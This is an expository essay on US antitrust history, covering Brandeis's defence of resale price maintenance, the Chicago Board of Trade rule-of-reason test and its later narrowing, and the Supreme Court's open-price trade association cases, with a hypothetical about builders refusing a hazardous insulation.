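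Brandeis wrote that only facts could show whether a trade practice served the public, but he gave no figures on how many shops had dropped a brand after price cuts or how far its sales had fallen. He relied instead on what he called abundant experience. His historical evidence was mostly about Standard Oil and the Tobacco Trust, which had cut the prices of their own products to ruin rival producers. A department store that cuts the price of a watch has no reason to ruin the company that makes it.

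### Efficient shops and dealers' cartels

A price floor prevents profitable discounts as well as loss leaders. Suppose shops buy a watch for 70 cents, and an ordinary shop spends another 25 cents per watch on rent, wages and other costs, while a better-run shop spends 10. The better-run shop could sell the watch for 85 cents all year and make a profit of five cents on each, but the one-dollar floor forbids it.

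Opponents claimed that such differences were common. Sutherland repeats their estimates that the cost of doing business was 12 to 22 percent for grocers, 24 to 30 percent for drugstores and 22 to 30 percent for department stores. By these figures, costs hardly differ between drugstores and department stores but vary a good deal within each trade. A price floor might therefore stop an efficient small druggist, as well as a department store, from cutting prices.

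Brandeis's partial answer was that dealers should be free to set the price of unknown goods and of goods sold under their own names. He thought a brand's owner deserved a say only when a dealer used the brand to attract customers. Under this rule, an efficient shop could offer a cheap watch of its own, but it could not pass on its savings to customers who wanted the Ingersoll. If manufacturers set minimum prices for most popular goods, the shop would have few ways left to compete on price.

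Brandeis also believed that any conspicuous price cut made the public think the usual price was exorbitant. But if an efficient shop can profit at 85 cents, the public is right to think that a dollar includes a high retail margin. A law against selling for less than the shop paid would have stopped the 65-cent sale and allowed the 85-cent price. The evidence about loss leaders supports that narrower law better than it supports a price floor.

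The other danger is that a vertical contract can enforce a horizontal agreement. Shops that agree to keep prices up have a hard time catching members who cheat. If they persuade the manufacturer to set a minimum price, the manufacturer can police the agreement for them by refusing to supply the cheaters. This was a real possibility in 1913, when the Supreme Court ruled on a combination in the book trade that supplied copyrighted books only to dealers who maintained the retail price. The Court held that copyright did not authorize agreements in unlawful restraint of trade.

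Brandeis's comparison with the trusts does not address this problem. It assumes that a manufacturer picks the retail price that suits its own sales. But *Restriction of Retail Price Cutting with Emphasis on the Drug Industry* (Merrell, Grether and Kittelle 1936), a government study, describes early price maintenance as a scheme by manufacturers to win retailers' goodwill. If druggists prefer brands with a protected margin, each manufacturer has a reason to offer one, and competition between brands then does little to reduce the margin. Opponents of price maintenance made a related argument in a 1920 US Supreme Court case about Schrader's Son, a manufacturer. According to the Court's official report, they claimed that such systems made it extremely easy for dealers to raise prices by acting together.

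### The American Fair Trade League and the Stevens bill

Manufacturers formed the American Fair Trade League soon after *Dr. Miles*, and the historian Richard John, in a review for Jotwell, describes it as a direct response to the decision. Its members relied on independent shops to sell their goods. Its chief counsel, Gilbert Montague, had just defended Standard Oil. Brandeis supplied the phrase "fair trade" as a more attractive name for price maintenance. Phillips Sawyer writes that he also helped these businesses organize their lobbying and lawsuits, so his article was part of a campaign.

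The League's aims were broader than the case Brandeis made in Harper's Weekly. According to Phillips Sawyer's paper *The Economics and Ideology of American Fair Trade*, the League wanted looser antitrust laws so that firms could cooperate instead of consolidating, and it hoped to end "over-production" as well as cutthroat competition. Setting the retail price of one company's watches does not limit how many watches the industry makes. That takes an agreement among competitors, and Brandeis said price maintenance was not such an agreement. He was also sympathetic to some agreements among competitors. In *California Fair Trade*, Phillips Sawyer says Brandeis saw associations of independent owners as little different from labor unions or farm cooperatives.

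The League's main hope was the Stevens bill, which would have let manufacturers of trademarked goods set retail prices. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce (1915) held hearings on it between February 1914 and January 1915, and Brandeis testified. Sutherland summarizes the conditions in a later version, the Stephens-Ashurst bill:

- The seller could have no monopoly or control of the market for that class of goods, and no price agreement with anyone else about them.
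- It had to file its wholesale and retail prices with the Federal Trade Commission.
- It had to charge dealers in like circumstances the same prices, apart from stated differences such as quantity and place of delivery.
- A shop could sell below the floor when it was closing down, clearing stock or disposing of damaged goods, but it first had to give the seller a chance to take the goods back.

These conditions come close to Brandeis's distinction between an independent producer and a trust, and they would have made the prices public, but they set no limit on the size of the company. Sutherland also reports doubts about how well they would work. Officials would struggle to decide in advance whether a seller controlled its market. If rival manufacturers filed identical price lists, the government would find it very hard to prove that they had agreed on them. No one would check whether a price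 was higher than the manufacturer needed to protect its business. Sutherland thought the bill was a fair starting point but wanted stronger provisions against monopoly and some limit on prices.

Congress never passed the bill. Merrell and colleagues count thirty-three price-maintenance bills between the Congress that met in 1913 and the one elected in 1932, all of which failed. California passed the first fair-trade law in 1931.

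### What *Colgate* allowed

The Supreme Court gave manufacturers a limited alternative in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). By Dunn's account, a manufacturer without an unlawful monopoly could recommend a retail price, explain to dealers why it was fair, announce that it would not supply anyone who charged less, and then refuse to supply those who did. It had to do all this alone. If a dealer agreed to keep to the price, even by implication, the arrangement became an illegal contract. In the Schrader case a year later, the Court explained that the manufacturer in *Colgate* had merely chosen its own customers, while a resale-price agreement took away the dealers' control of their own affairs.

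The difference was hard to apply. A discounter cut off by the maker can buy the same watches from a wholesaler. To prevent this, the maker needs wholesalers and shops to report discounters and refuse to resell to them. In 1922 the Court ruled against the Beech-Nut Packing Company for using cooperative methods of this kind. Sutherland expected refusals to sell to have only "partial and haphazard results". Merrell and colleagues later judged both refusal and selling through agents expensive and ineffective.

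As a justice, Brandeis ruled on the practice himself in a 1918 case about the resale price of phonographs. He joined the majority's result because he thought earlier decisions had settled the law, but added that his own views were different. He thought the underlying question was economic and should be decided on industrial and commercial facts. He and Holmes dissented when the Court reaffirmed *Dr. Miles* in the Schrader case.

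## Chicago Board of Trade and the rule of reason, 1918 to the present

Brandeis wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), which concerned an agreement among grain merchants on the price they would offer country sellers overnight. One paragraph, which lists the facts about a trade that judges should collect, became the standard statement of the rule of reason. Judges still quote it, but courts have since stopped applying it to price agreements and have limited the reasons a defendant may give in defense.

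### The call rule

The Chicago Board of Trade was an exchange with about 1,600 members, including brokers, millers and owners of grain elevators. They traded spot grain, which was already in Chicago, and futures, which were promises to deliver grain in a later month. They also bought grain "to arrive", meaning grain that was on its way to the city or that the seller promised to ship within a set time. Financial History (2018) explains that merchants used such contracts to lock in a price, which could also make it easier to borrow.

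Chicago merchants did most of their buying "to arrive" by mail. In the afternoon a merchant mailed offers to hundreds of country dealers in Illinois, Iowa and other grain states, naming a price for any number of carloads. A dealer who wanted to accept had to reply before the exchange opened at 9:30 the next morning. Until 1906 each merchant offered whatever price he liked. Then the Board set up the Call, a public auction for grain to arrive that followed the regular session and was nearly always over by two o'clock. After the Call ended, members could offer only its closing bid until the exchange reopened.

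Suppose corn closed at 60 cents on the Call and news of a frost came at four o'clock. Before 1906 a merchant who now thought corn was worth 62 cents could telegraph country dealers and offer 61. Under the rule he could offer only 60. He could still pay 62 for corn already in Chicago, or for corn on its way to St. Louis.

The federal government sued in February 1913, arguing that the members had agreed not to bid against each other during an important part of the business day. It compared them to the meatpackers whom the Court had stopped from making a similar agreement about cattle. It asked why the owner of wheat in a Chicago elevator should have a competitive market in the afternoon when the owner of wheat in the country had none. The Board replied that it wanted to shorten its members' hours and to break up a monopoly that four or five warehouse owners had acquired in this trade. The trial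 judge, Kenesaw Mountain Landis, struck out the claim about the monopoly and ruled for the government without writing an opinion.

### Brandeis's opinion

The Supreme Court reversed Landis 8–0, according to Ballotpedia's *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. United States*. Justice James McReynolds, who had been attorney general during part of the lawsuit, did not participate.

Brandeis rejected the government's premise that strong firms break the law whenever they agree on a price for part of the day. Every agreement about trade restrains somebody, he reasoned, since that is the purpose of an agreement. What mattered was whether the restraint "merely regulates and perhaps thereby promotes competition" or might suppress or even destroy it. To find out, he wrote, a court must ordinarily consider

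- the facts peculiar to the business, and its condition before and after the restraint
- the nature of the restraint and its actual or probable effect
- the history of the restraint, including the evil its authors saw, their reason for choosing this remedy and the result they wanted.

Brandeis added that good intentions would not save a harmful rule. He said a court should study a rule's purpose because knowing it helps the court interpret the facts and predict the consequences.

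Applying this to the Call, Brandeis described the rule as a limit on the hours in which members made prices. It covered a small part of the grain shipped to Chicago, for a small part of the day, and almost every country seller had another market within reach. He found no appreciable effect on general prices or on the total volume of grain coming to the city. He did find that the rule had improved the trade in nine ways:

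- It created a public market, where merchants had previously bid in private.
- It brought more of the trade into regular hours.
- It put buyers and sellers into more direct contact.
- It spread the business among many more Chicago merchants.
- It drew more country dealers into the trade and got them more bids, including bids from competing markets.
- It removed some of the risks of a private market, so that country dealers could work on a smaller margin and pay farmers more.
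- It let country dealers sell some grain to arrive that they would otherwise have had to consign to Chicago merchants or sell as futures.
- It let the Chicago merchants who supplied millers and exporters work on a smaller margin too.
- It let sellers deliver over any railroad, where previously the buyer had named one.

Several of these benefits came from making prices public, and Brandeis soon made a similar argument for trade associations that reported their members' prices. He ended his list of benefits by writing that limits on business hours "make a special appeal" when they shorten the working day. A shorter day benefits merchants and their clerks, but it doesn't promote competition.

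### What the rule actually did

The evidence for the findings was weaker than the opinion suggests. The government had not tried to prove that the rule raised or lowered prices, and the witnesses disagreed about its effect. In the trial record, *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1916), the trader James Patten, a government witness, testified that the rule made no difference to prices. Charles Schneider, a grain shipper, thought it had earned western sellers perhaps more than half a cent a bushel. J. P. Griffin, a vice president of the Board who had helped draft the rule, also believed producers got slightly more, but he doubted that even the most expert member could say for certain.

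The evidence about who wanted the rule is better. Griffin testified that the smaller merchants and country shippers supported it and the larger interests opposed it, after a quarrel bordering on "civil war". George Nichols, who chaired the committee that wrote it, said that some 200 "hangers on" had given way to two or three hundred active traders. But under cross-examination Griffin said that big buyers had used secret railroad rebates as a "club", and that the rebates had ended in the past few years. Some of the newcomers Brandeis credited to the rule may have owed their business to the end of the rebates. Griffin also conceded that on many days nobody traded a given grade on the Call, and that the price members then sent to the country often rested on a single bid.

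The government's best objection was that nearly all the benefits came from the public auction, not the overnight freeze. The Board could have held the Call and then left its members free to offer more. Brandeis's partial answer was that the freeze gave members a reason to attend. Without it, a large elevator company could have stayed away, waited for the closing bid and then privately offered country dealers a quarter of a cent more. If enough buyers had done that, the auction would have failed.

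The law professor Peter Carstensen studied the record and came to a similar conclusion. In an abstract reproduced in *Carstensen on the Chicago Board of Trade Case* (Ernst 2023), he argues that the members were jointly building a more efficient market and that the rule most likely protected their work from opportunists. On this reading, the freeze was an ancillary restraint, like the baker's promise not to compete.

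Boyle's *Speculation and the Chicago Board of Trade* (1920), which is sympathetic to the Board, supports part of this account. Some large elevator companies had been wiring secret overnight bids to the country, and they could safely bid for large quantities because they had storage. Boyle also describes the rule that replaced the Call rule in October 1913, eight months after the government sued. It let a member offer any price overnight if he notified a "reasonable number" of competing firms, in practice twenty to thirty, and filed a notice with the Board's secretary. This prevented secret bids without freezing the price, so the freeze was probably stricter than it needed to be. Brandeis did not discuss the replacement. He held that Landis had been wrong to exclude evidence about the Call rule's history, but he ordered the suit dismissed instead of sending it back for a judge to hear that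 evidence.

The test Brandeis wrote was broader than his own program. It contains no presumption like the 30 percent one in the 1912 bills, and it does not reserve lenient treatment for small firms. The case concerned the members of the Board, who ran the leading grain market in the world.

### Many factors and no weights

Critics complain that Brandeis listed a dozen factors without saying how much weight each should carry. An article whose abstract Sokol posted argues that trial judges have found Brandeis's formula unwieldy for this reason and have struggled to develop predictable standards. *Sailing A Sea Of Doubt*, a critique of the rule of reason, proposes abandoning the opinion.

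The call rule shows the difficulty. Suppose a judge knew that the rule earned farmers half a cent a bushel on ordinary evenings and cost them a cent on evenings with a frost. He would still have to know how often it froze, and whether a dealer who heard about the frost could wait for a higher bid in the morning. If alert dealers gained while others lost, Brandeis's paragraph would not help the judge decide between them.

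Carstensen defends the opinion by denying that it called for this sort of weighing. In the abstract that Ernst reproduces, he describes the 1918 test as a focused inquiry into the restraint's purpose and its relation to the members' joint work. This is a convincing account of how Brandeis decided the case, since so much of the opinion describes how the market worked. But most later judges read the famous paragraph without the trial record, and it reads like an open list. Flexibility also has a practical justification, because every exchange has rules about hours, contracts and membership, and none could operate if courts condemned every restraint.

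### Price agreements and small grocers

Business groups could also use an open list of factors to defend ordinary price-fixing. The Court started to prevent this in 1927, when it refused to let makers of bathroom pottery argue that their agreed prices were reasonable. Brandeis took no part in that case. The Court went further in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Company* (1940), the year after he retired. Major oil companies in the Midwest had arranged to buy independent refiners' surplus gasoline to keep it from flooding the spot market and lowering prices. They had not agreed on a specific price, and they said they were stopping destructive price-cutting, an argument that had helped coal producers in the *Appalachian Coals* case of 1933. Justice William O. Douglas held that an agreement to raise, lower or stabilize prices is illegal per se, whatever evils it was meant to cure.

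Douglas did not overrule *Chicago Board of Trade*. He explained that the call rule had not been aimed at controlling prices, had affected little of the trade and had helped to create an open market. After 1940, competitors could still use the 1918 test to defend rules about how a market operates, but not to defend price-fixing, even if they were small and struggling.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972) is the harder case for anyone who shares Brandeis's sympathies. Topco was a cooperative of about 25 small and medium-sized supermarket chains in 33 states. Large chains had their own store brands, which a small chain could not easily produce alone. Topco therefore bought more than 1,000 products for its members and supplied most of them under brands it owned. Each member had a territory where, in practice, no other member could sell Topco brands. To join, a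 chain needed the votes of 75 percent of the members, or 85 percent if a member within 100 miles objected.

The members averaged about 6 percent of sales in their areas. Topco argued that nobody would invest in promoting a brand that a nearby competitor could also sell, and that the program would collapse without territories. The trial judge agreed that the arrangement helped the members compete with the big chains, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed him. It held that competitors who divide territories break the law per se, and that Topco had no authority to decide that competition against the large chains was worth more than competition among its own members. Congress should make that trade-off, the Court said, if anyone did. The Court also said that judges "are of limited utility in examining difficult economic problems", which is nearly the opposite of what Brandeis had asked of them.

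The Topco decision left little of Brandeis's idea that small firms may give up some competition among themselves to survive against large ones. The majority even invoked the freedom of every business, "no matter how small", to compete. In the decision's favor, Topco's members together sold $2.3 billion of groceries in 1967, more than all but three national chains, and some were as strong locally as any competitor. Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting, pointed to evidence that the Topco brands would probably disappear without the territories, but they survived. On remand the trial court let the cooperative give each member an area of primary responsibility without forbidding sales elsewhere, so the grocers, like the Board of Trade in 1913, turned out to have a milder rule available.

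### Engineers and public safety

The Court later became more willing to hear business justifications. *Tracing the Evolving Scope* (Rooney 2021) dates the change to a 1977 decision about a manufacturer's limits on where its dealers could sell, after which courts applied the rule of reason more widely and paid more attention to the economic setting. But in 1978 the Court ruled out one kind of justification completely.

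The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade its members, about 69,000 engineers, to submit competitive bids. A client had to choose an engineer on reputation and skill before discussing the fee. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, making bridges and buildings less safe. The argument had some merit, because a client who hires the cheapest engineer may not discover the mistake for years, and the people who use the bridge or building had no part in the choice.

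In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the Court that the rule of reason considers only a restraint's effect on competition. A defendant may argue that a restraint makes competition work better, but not that competition itself is harmful in its trade, because Congress settled that question in the Sherman Act. Stevens therefore did not ask whether the society's argument was true, and he called it a "frontal assault" on the statute's basic policy. An industry that thinks competition is dangerous has to take its case to Congress. Stevens did leave room for ethical rules that promote competition, such as rules against deceiving clients.

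Stevens reasonably relied on *Chicago Board of Trade* for this, since Brandeis too had asked whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition and had said that good motives are no excuse. But Brandeis had also counted the shorter working day in the Board's favor, which a court could not do after 1978.

### The present steps

Courts now organize the inquiry as a sequence of burdens. The Supreme Court set it out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

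1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive reason for the restraint.
3. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive measure could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

The case concerned contracts that stopped shops from steering customers toward credit cards with lower fees. The states that sued showed that shops paid higher fees, but they lost at step one because the Court held that they also had to take account of the cardholders on the other side of the transaction.

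In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court applied the steps of the rule of reason to colleges that had agreed to limit what they gave their athletes. It unanimously upheld an order against their limits on education-related benefits. The colleges had asked for more lenient review, partly on the ground that their rules served education and amateur sport. The Court told them, as it had told the engineers, to take such arguments to Congress. It also warned that the steps are not a "rote checklist".

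These steps answer some of the complaints about Brandeis's list, since each side knows what it has to prove and when. They also favor defendants. The 1912 bills would have made the firms justify their restraint, whereas today the plaintiff must make its case first and usually fails. Of 897 rule-of-reason decisions since 1977, 809 ended at step one, according to a count the Court cited in *Alston*. Scholars disagree about whether this is a fault. *Against The Sliding Scale*, a reply to Andrew Gavil and Steven Salop, summarizes them as arguing that courts demand too much evidence from plaintiffs and so let harmful restraints survive.

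### Small builders and a risky material

The tests of 1918 and 1978 give different results in a hypothetical case that resembles AI safety agreements but is simpler. Twelve small builders put up 30 percent of the new houses in a county. The building code allows an insulating foam that saves $2,000 a house but gives off poisonous smoke when it burns. After a fatal fire, the twelve agree to stop using the foam, though each still sets its own prices.

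A judge using the 1918 test would hear about the fire and learn that buyers cannot see inside a wall, and that a builder who gave up the foam on his own would lose jobs to competitors who charged $2,000 less. He would note that the twelve builders still compete on everything else, and that others still offer houses with foam. He would probably conclude that the agreement merely regulates competition.

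Under the 1978 test, the builders cannot win by arguing that competition forces them to build dangerous houses, because the Court rejected the same argument from the engineers about bridges. They might still win because of their small market share, rather than because the foam is dangerous. They have only 30 percent of the market, so a plaintiff would struggle to prove substantial harm to buyers, who can get the cheaper house elsewhere.

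Now suppose the agreement covers 90 percent of new houses, so most buyers have lost the cheaper option. This would count against the builders under the 1918 test, but the judge could still consider the fire as the evil they were trying to cure, and the remark about the working day suggests that Brandeis would have given safety some weight. The outcome would be uncertain. Under the 1978 test, the builders would need to show a benefit to competition, such as a common standard that lets buyers trust what is inside the walls. The plaintiff would answer that a label on each house would do the same and leave buyers free to choose. The builders would probably lose, even though the foam is as dangerous as it was when the agreement covered 30 percent of new houses.

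The builders could improve their chances by having independent fire experts write the standard. In *Allied Tube and Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court acknowledged that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products, but said private safety standards can still help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps interested firms from biasing the result. The builders could also jointly ask the county to ban the foam. Antitrust law generally does not prevent competitors from petitioning a government, and a ban would also bind the builders who had refused to join.

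## Open-price associations in the Supreme Court, 1911–1936

In the grain case, Brandeis praised the Chicago merchants for making their prices public. Most manufacturers had no exchange that published prices. A maker of steel frames or oak boards learned his competitors' prices mainly from customers, who had a reason to understate them. Members of an open-price association reported their prices, sales and stocks to one another. In five cases between 1921 and 1936, the Supreme Court had to decide whether such reports helped firms compete or avoid competing.

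### Eddy's plan

Arthur Jerome Eddy, a Chicago lawyer who organized open-price associations, wrote the movement's handbook, *The New Competition* (1912). He linked secret prices to an old, false form of competition and fixed prices to illegal combinations. He thought competition was real only when each competitor could judge what the others were doing.

For contractors who bid on individual jobs, such as steel buildings, his plan worked like this:

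1. Members reported every customer inquiry to a secretary who had no connection with any of them. He kept the individual inquiries to himself and sent out a weekly bulletin on the volume of work in prospect.
2. Members filed every bid. The secretary held the first bid on a job until a second arrived, then sent each bidder a copy of the other's.
3. A bidder could lower his price at any time, but he had to tell the others soon enough for them to respond.
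4. The winner filed the signed contract, and the secretary reported it to the losing bidders.
5. At least once a month the members met. The chairman called each name in turn, and the others questioned that member about the jobs he had won.

A skeptical member could file his bids sealed, but then he learned nothing about the other bids until the customer had signed.

Suppose Smith bids $10,000 for a steel frame that would cost him $9,000 to build, and Jones, whose costs are the same, bids $9,600. If bids are secret, Smith can drop to $9,500 and perhaps win the job. Under Eddy's plan, he has to tell Jones about the new bid, and Jones can then offer $9,400. Smith's cut has probably gained him nothing, and whoever builds the frame will be paid less. After a few such jobs, Smith may stop cutting his bids.

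Eddy insisted that nobody promised to hold a price, but he openly expected an exchange of information to stabilize prices better than an agreement would, because businessmen broke their agreements. He observed that prices were steadiest where each firm "refrains instinctively from cutting because he knows if one cuts all will". He also expected members to be asked at meetings why they had lowered a bid after seeing a competitor's, which suggests that they were not entirely free to cut prices.

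Eddy's plan also differed from Brandeis's program in two respects. Brandeis wanted small firms to cooperate so that they could stay independent of large ones. Eddy thought small firms needed the information most, but he expected that in many industries they would soon survive only by cooperating with large ones. He also left customers out of the routine he described, even though he defined an open price as one that they knew too. His ideal was an exchange where anyone interested could read the bids off a blackboard, but he found it hard enough to get competitors to show each other their bids.

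### The hardwood mills

Two older groups merged in December 1918 to form the American Hardwood Manufacturers' Association, which ran an "Open Competition Plan" for lumber. Its organizers copied, almost word for word, Eddy's central proposition that knowing actual prices was enough to keep prices stable. Of the association's 400 members, 365 took part. Justice John Clarke, who wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, said these participants ran only 5 percent of the country's hardwood mills but produced a third of its hardwood.

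Members sent in copies of their orders and invoices every day, with the buyer's name and the price. Every month they reported their production, stocks and price lists. In return they received weekly lists of individual sales and shipments, monthly figures for each member's production and stock, and a summary of all members' price lists. F. R. Gadd, the plan's Manager of Statistics, added letters about the state of the market. Four regional groups each met monthly, and before each meeting members received a questionnaire about their expected production and their view of the outlook. Gadd and several members repeatedly warned against producing more.

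Hardwood prices rose steeply in 1919. Clarke cited increases ranging from a third to almost 300 percent for varieties of oak. The federal government sued, and a court in Tennessee ordered the reports to stop. An order in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U. S. v. American Column and Lumber Co* also forbade members to discuss prices at their upcoming meetings or exchange predictions that high prices would last.

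According to the official report of *American Column & Lumber Company et al. v. United States* (1921), the mills blamed the price rise on low stocks after the war, sudden demand and heavy rain in the southern forests. The Department of Agriculture had reached the same conclusion. The mills pointed out that members charged different prices for the same grade and that sales of machinery to hardwood mills had reached record levels. Fewer than a third of the members usually attended the meetings. The mills also asked why producers of a third of the lumber would limit output in a boom and leave the profits to everyone else.

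That last argument is good but not conclusive. Outsiders normally defeat a partial cartel by producing more, but in 1919 rain was holding many of them back too, so restraint by a third of the industry might have raised prices for a few months. Outsiders' prices rose along with the members' prices, but this proves little because either rain or collusion would have caused it.

Eddy thought it safer for competitors to report past sales than to announce future prices, since a firm that reports what it has done promises nothing. The government's lawyers argued that reports of past sales were more useful for controlling prices, because businessmen often lied about their intentions, while invoices were reliable. Under the plan, they said, every member would learn of a price cut within days.

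The Court ruled against the mills by six votes to three. Clarke called the plan "an old evil in a new dress". Without requiring a formal agreement to limit output, he inferred a common purpose from the warnings, the detail of the reports, the members' interest in following their most intelligent competitors, and their fear of exposure if they cut prices. He wrote that "genuine competitors" do not report the smallest details of their business to their rivals.

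### The dissents of Holmes and Brandeis

Holmes dissented briefly. He thought the Sherman Act was not aimed at knowledge, and that traders ought to have the facts when forecasting the market. He found the injunction "surprising" in a country that believed in free speech. He thought it kept backwoods mills ignorant so that large buyers in the cities could take advantage of them.

Brandeis (1921) wrote a longer opinion, which Justice Joseph McKenna joined. He began with the structure of the industry. There were more than 9,000 hardwood mills east of a line from Minnesota to Texas, and the members owned about 470 of them, spread over eighteen states. Most mills stood near the forests, far from their markets. The government published figures on grain, cotton, coal and oil, but nobody published them for hardwood. Without the plan, large firms would know more than small ones because they could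 afford their own statistical bureaus, and city dealers would know more than either.

Brandeis accepted that the plan might have raised average prices, but denied that this made it illegal. He thought the law prohibited coercion, and he saw none here. Members charged what they could get and ran their mills at very different rates. The association warned them about overproduction but asked only for self-restraint, and they seem to have ignored the warnings. He accepted that an arrangement could be unlawful even if nobody signed an agreement. "The essence of restraint is power", he wrote, and advice from a dominant firm can amount to a command, but the hardwood mills had no dominant firm.

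Brandeis also argued that the association operated openly, since it filed its reports with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission and buyers could attend its meetings. Clarke answered that the reports went only to sellers, whereas both buyers and sellers could read published grain prices. Both men had a point, because a furniture maker in Chicago could probably have obtained the figures, but the mills received them every week with an expert's interpretation.

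Finally, Brandeis asked whether mills that could not cooperate would merge instead. In 1920 the Court had refused to break up U.S. Steel, a single corporation that controlled about half its industry. Now it was punishing 365 separate companies that together produced a third of the hardwood. Weston's 1940 article *The Application of the Sherman Act to "Integrated" and "Loose" Industrial Combinations* supports the contrast. It reports that no case about a merged company had reached the Supreme Court in ten years, while cases about associations had become the usual kind. But Brandeis named no mills that were planning to merge, and all 365 companies would have had to merge to control even a third of the hardwood.

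Brandeis's description of the members as a multitude of small rivals is only partly right. The average member produced less than 0.1 percent of the country's hardwood. But if the members had 5 percent of the mills and a third of the output, their average mill produced about nine times as much as an outsider's. Most of the smallest mills, which by his account had the most to gain from the information, had not joined. The members' combined share was also slightly above the 30 percent threshold in the bills he supported in 1912, though he could reply that the threshold mattered only once someone had proved a restraint.

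### How reports help small firms and expose price cuts

Suppose a remote mill has 100,000 board feet of oak to sell. It last sold oak at $40 per thousand feet, and a city buyer now offers $42, although similar lumber is selling elsewhere for $55. If the owner sees the $55 price in a sales report, he can hold out for it and earn $1,300 more. The mills' average price would then rise without collusion. In another month, the report might show large unsold stocks and lead him to accept less. So Brandeis was right that higher prices under the plan did not by themselves prove a restraint.

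George Stigler described the opposite danger in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). Firms that collude need to catch members who secretly cut their prices, and the sooner they do, the less a member gains from a secret cut. He thought the ideal way to catch them was the sealed bidding used by public authorities, who open the bids in public and identify each bidder. Eddy had presented bidding on public work as a model of honest dealing.

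A simple model shows why speed matters. A firm that keeps to a collusive price earns C every week. A firm that cheats earns a larger amount, D, for T weeks, until the others find out. Competition then reduces everyone's profit to zero for good. The discount factor d is the value today of a dollar of next week's profit. Keeping to the price is worth C/(1 − d) in total, and cheating is worth D(1 − d^T)/(1 − d). Collusion therefore holds only if

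d^T ≥ 1 − C/D.

If a firm earns $200 a week by colluding and $1,000 by cheating, C/D is 0.2. With d at 0.98, keeping to the price is worth $10,000.

| Weeks until the others find out | Total value of cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 |
| 4 | $3,882 |
| 11 | $9,963 |
| 12 | $10,764 |
| 26 | $20,430 |

Collusion survives if the firms detect cheating within about 11 weeks, but fails if they learn of each other's prices only through rumor and half-yearly accounts. Under the hardwood plan, members saw each other's sales in weekly reports within about two weeks.

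The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A factor of 0.98 a week is low unless it also covers the chance that the arrangement will collapse for some other reason. Raising it to 0.995 raises the limit from 11 weeks to 44. The number of firms matters even more. If identical firms share a market equally and a cheater can take all of it, C/D is one divided by the number of firms, so a C/D of 0.2 describes an industry of five. With the factor still at 0.98, the limit is three weeks for 15 firms and about a day for 365.

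No lumber mill could have supplied the whole market, so the reward for cheating was much smaller than that. But the punishment was also less credible, because 364 companies were unlikely to start a price war over one mill selling some oak cheaply. The model therefore gives some support to Brandeis's view that the number of firms matters. But it only shows when collusion can last, not whether the firms in a particular trade are colluding.

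The owner of a remote mill needs recent average prices and total stocks to judge the market. Competitors who want to punish a price-cutter need to know who sold what to whom, preferably that week. This suggests that a report should give averages without names, which would help the mill owner judge the market nearly as well as the hardwood plan did but would be of little use for punishing price-cutters. American antitrust enforcers later wrote similar conditions into guidance on data sharing, which they withdrew in 2023.

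### Linseed oil, flooring and cement

In 1923 the Court, this time including Holmes and Brandeis, ruled unanimously against twelve producers of linseed oil. The producers subscribed to a bureau that collected their price lists and the details of their dealings with named customers. Each had to keep to its listed prices unless it immediately notified the bureau of a change, which the bureau passed on to the others. Subscribers put down a deposit that they could lose for disobeying, paid a fine if they missed the monthly meeting, and promised to reveal no secrets. Their customers knew none of this. The plan thus involved coercion and secrecy, neither of which Brandeis had found in the hardwood plan.

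Two years later the Court approved two associations on the same day. The first was a group of 22 flooring manufacturers that accounted for about 70 percent of production, according to LexPlug's *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Ass'n v. United States*. Members reported their sales, prices and stocks to a secretary, who circulated the figures without saying whose they were. The figures covered past transactions, and the association published them in trade journals that nearly all the buyers read.

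The association also circulated average production costs and a book of freight rates. The government claimed that members added the two to reach a common minimum price, relying partly on evidence about older combinations that the association had replaced. In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925), the Court found no evidence of a present agreement. Stone, the newest justice, wrote that firms do not become conspirators merely because better information makes prices steadier.

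The other case, *Cement Mfrs.' Protective Ass'n et al. v. United States* (1925), involved 19 companies that were trying to prevent a kind of fraud by contractors. A contractor could reserve cement for a specific job at a fixed price without having to take it. LexPlug's *Cement Manufacturers Protective Ass'n v. United States* compares these contracts to options. For example, a contractor who needs 1,000 barrels for a bridge might reserve 1,000 from each of three mills at $2 a barrel. If the price rises to $2.50, he orders all 3,000 and makes $1,000 on the 2,000 he does not need. If the price falls, he buys none at $2. The mills reported these contracts to one another so that they could spot duplicates and refuse to deliver the excess.

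The cement reports named the customer and the job, so a plan could be lawful without keeping customers anonymous. The reports were limited, though, to contracts already signed, and they had a purpose other than watching prices. The companies charged nearly identical prices, but Stone considered this natural for a standardized product and found no proof that they had agreed to set them.

Market power does not easily explain why these rulings differ from the hardwood case, since the flooring companies were fewer and controlled twice as large a share of their trade. Carrott (1970), in *The Supreme Court and American Trade Associations, 1921–1925*, attributes the change mainly to the mood of the decade, in which cooperation in business had become more respectable than strict competition. That is plausible, but the Court's membership had also changed. Three of the six justices who voted against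 the hardwood mills had left by 1925. Two others, Taft and McReynolds, dissented in the flooring and cement cases, and only Willis Van Devanter switched sides. The facts also differed, since the flooring association had no one like Gadd urging members to produce less, and its buyers could read the figures.

### The Sugar Institute

Fifteen companies set up the Sugar Institute in the late 1920s. Together they refined 70 to 80 percent of the sugar Americans consumed. Refiners had been giving secret rebates to favored customers. To end this, the Institute's members agreed to announce their prices and terms publicly in advance and keep to them until they announced a change. They also restricted long-term contracts, quantity discounts, freight allowances and the use of brokers and warehouses.

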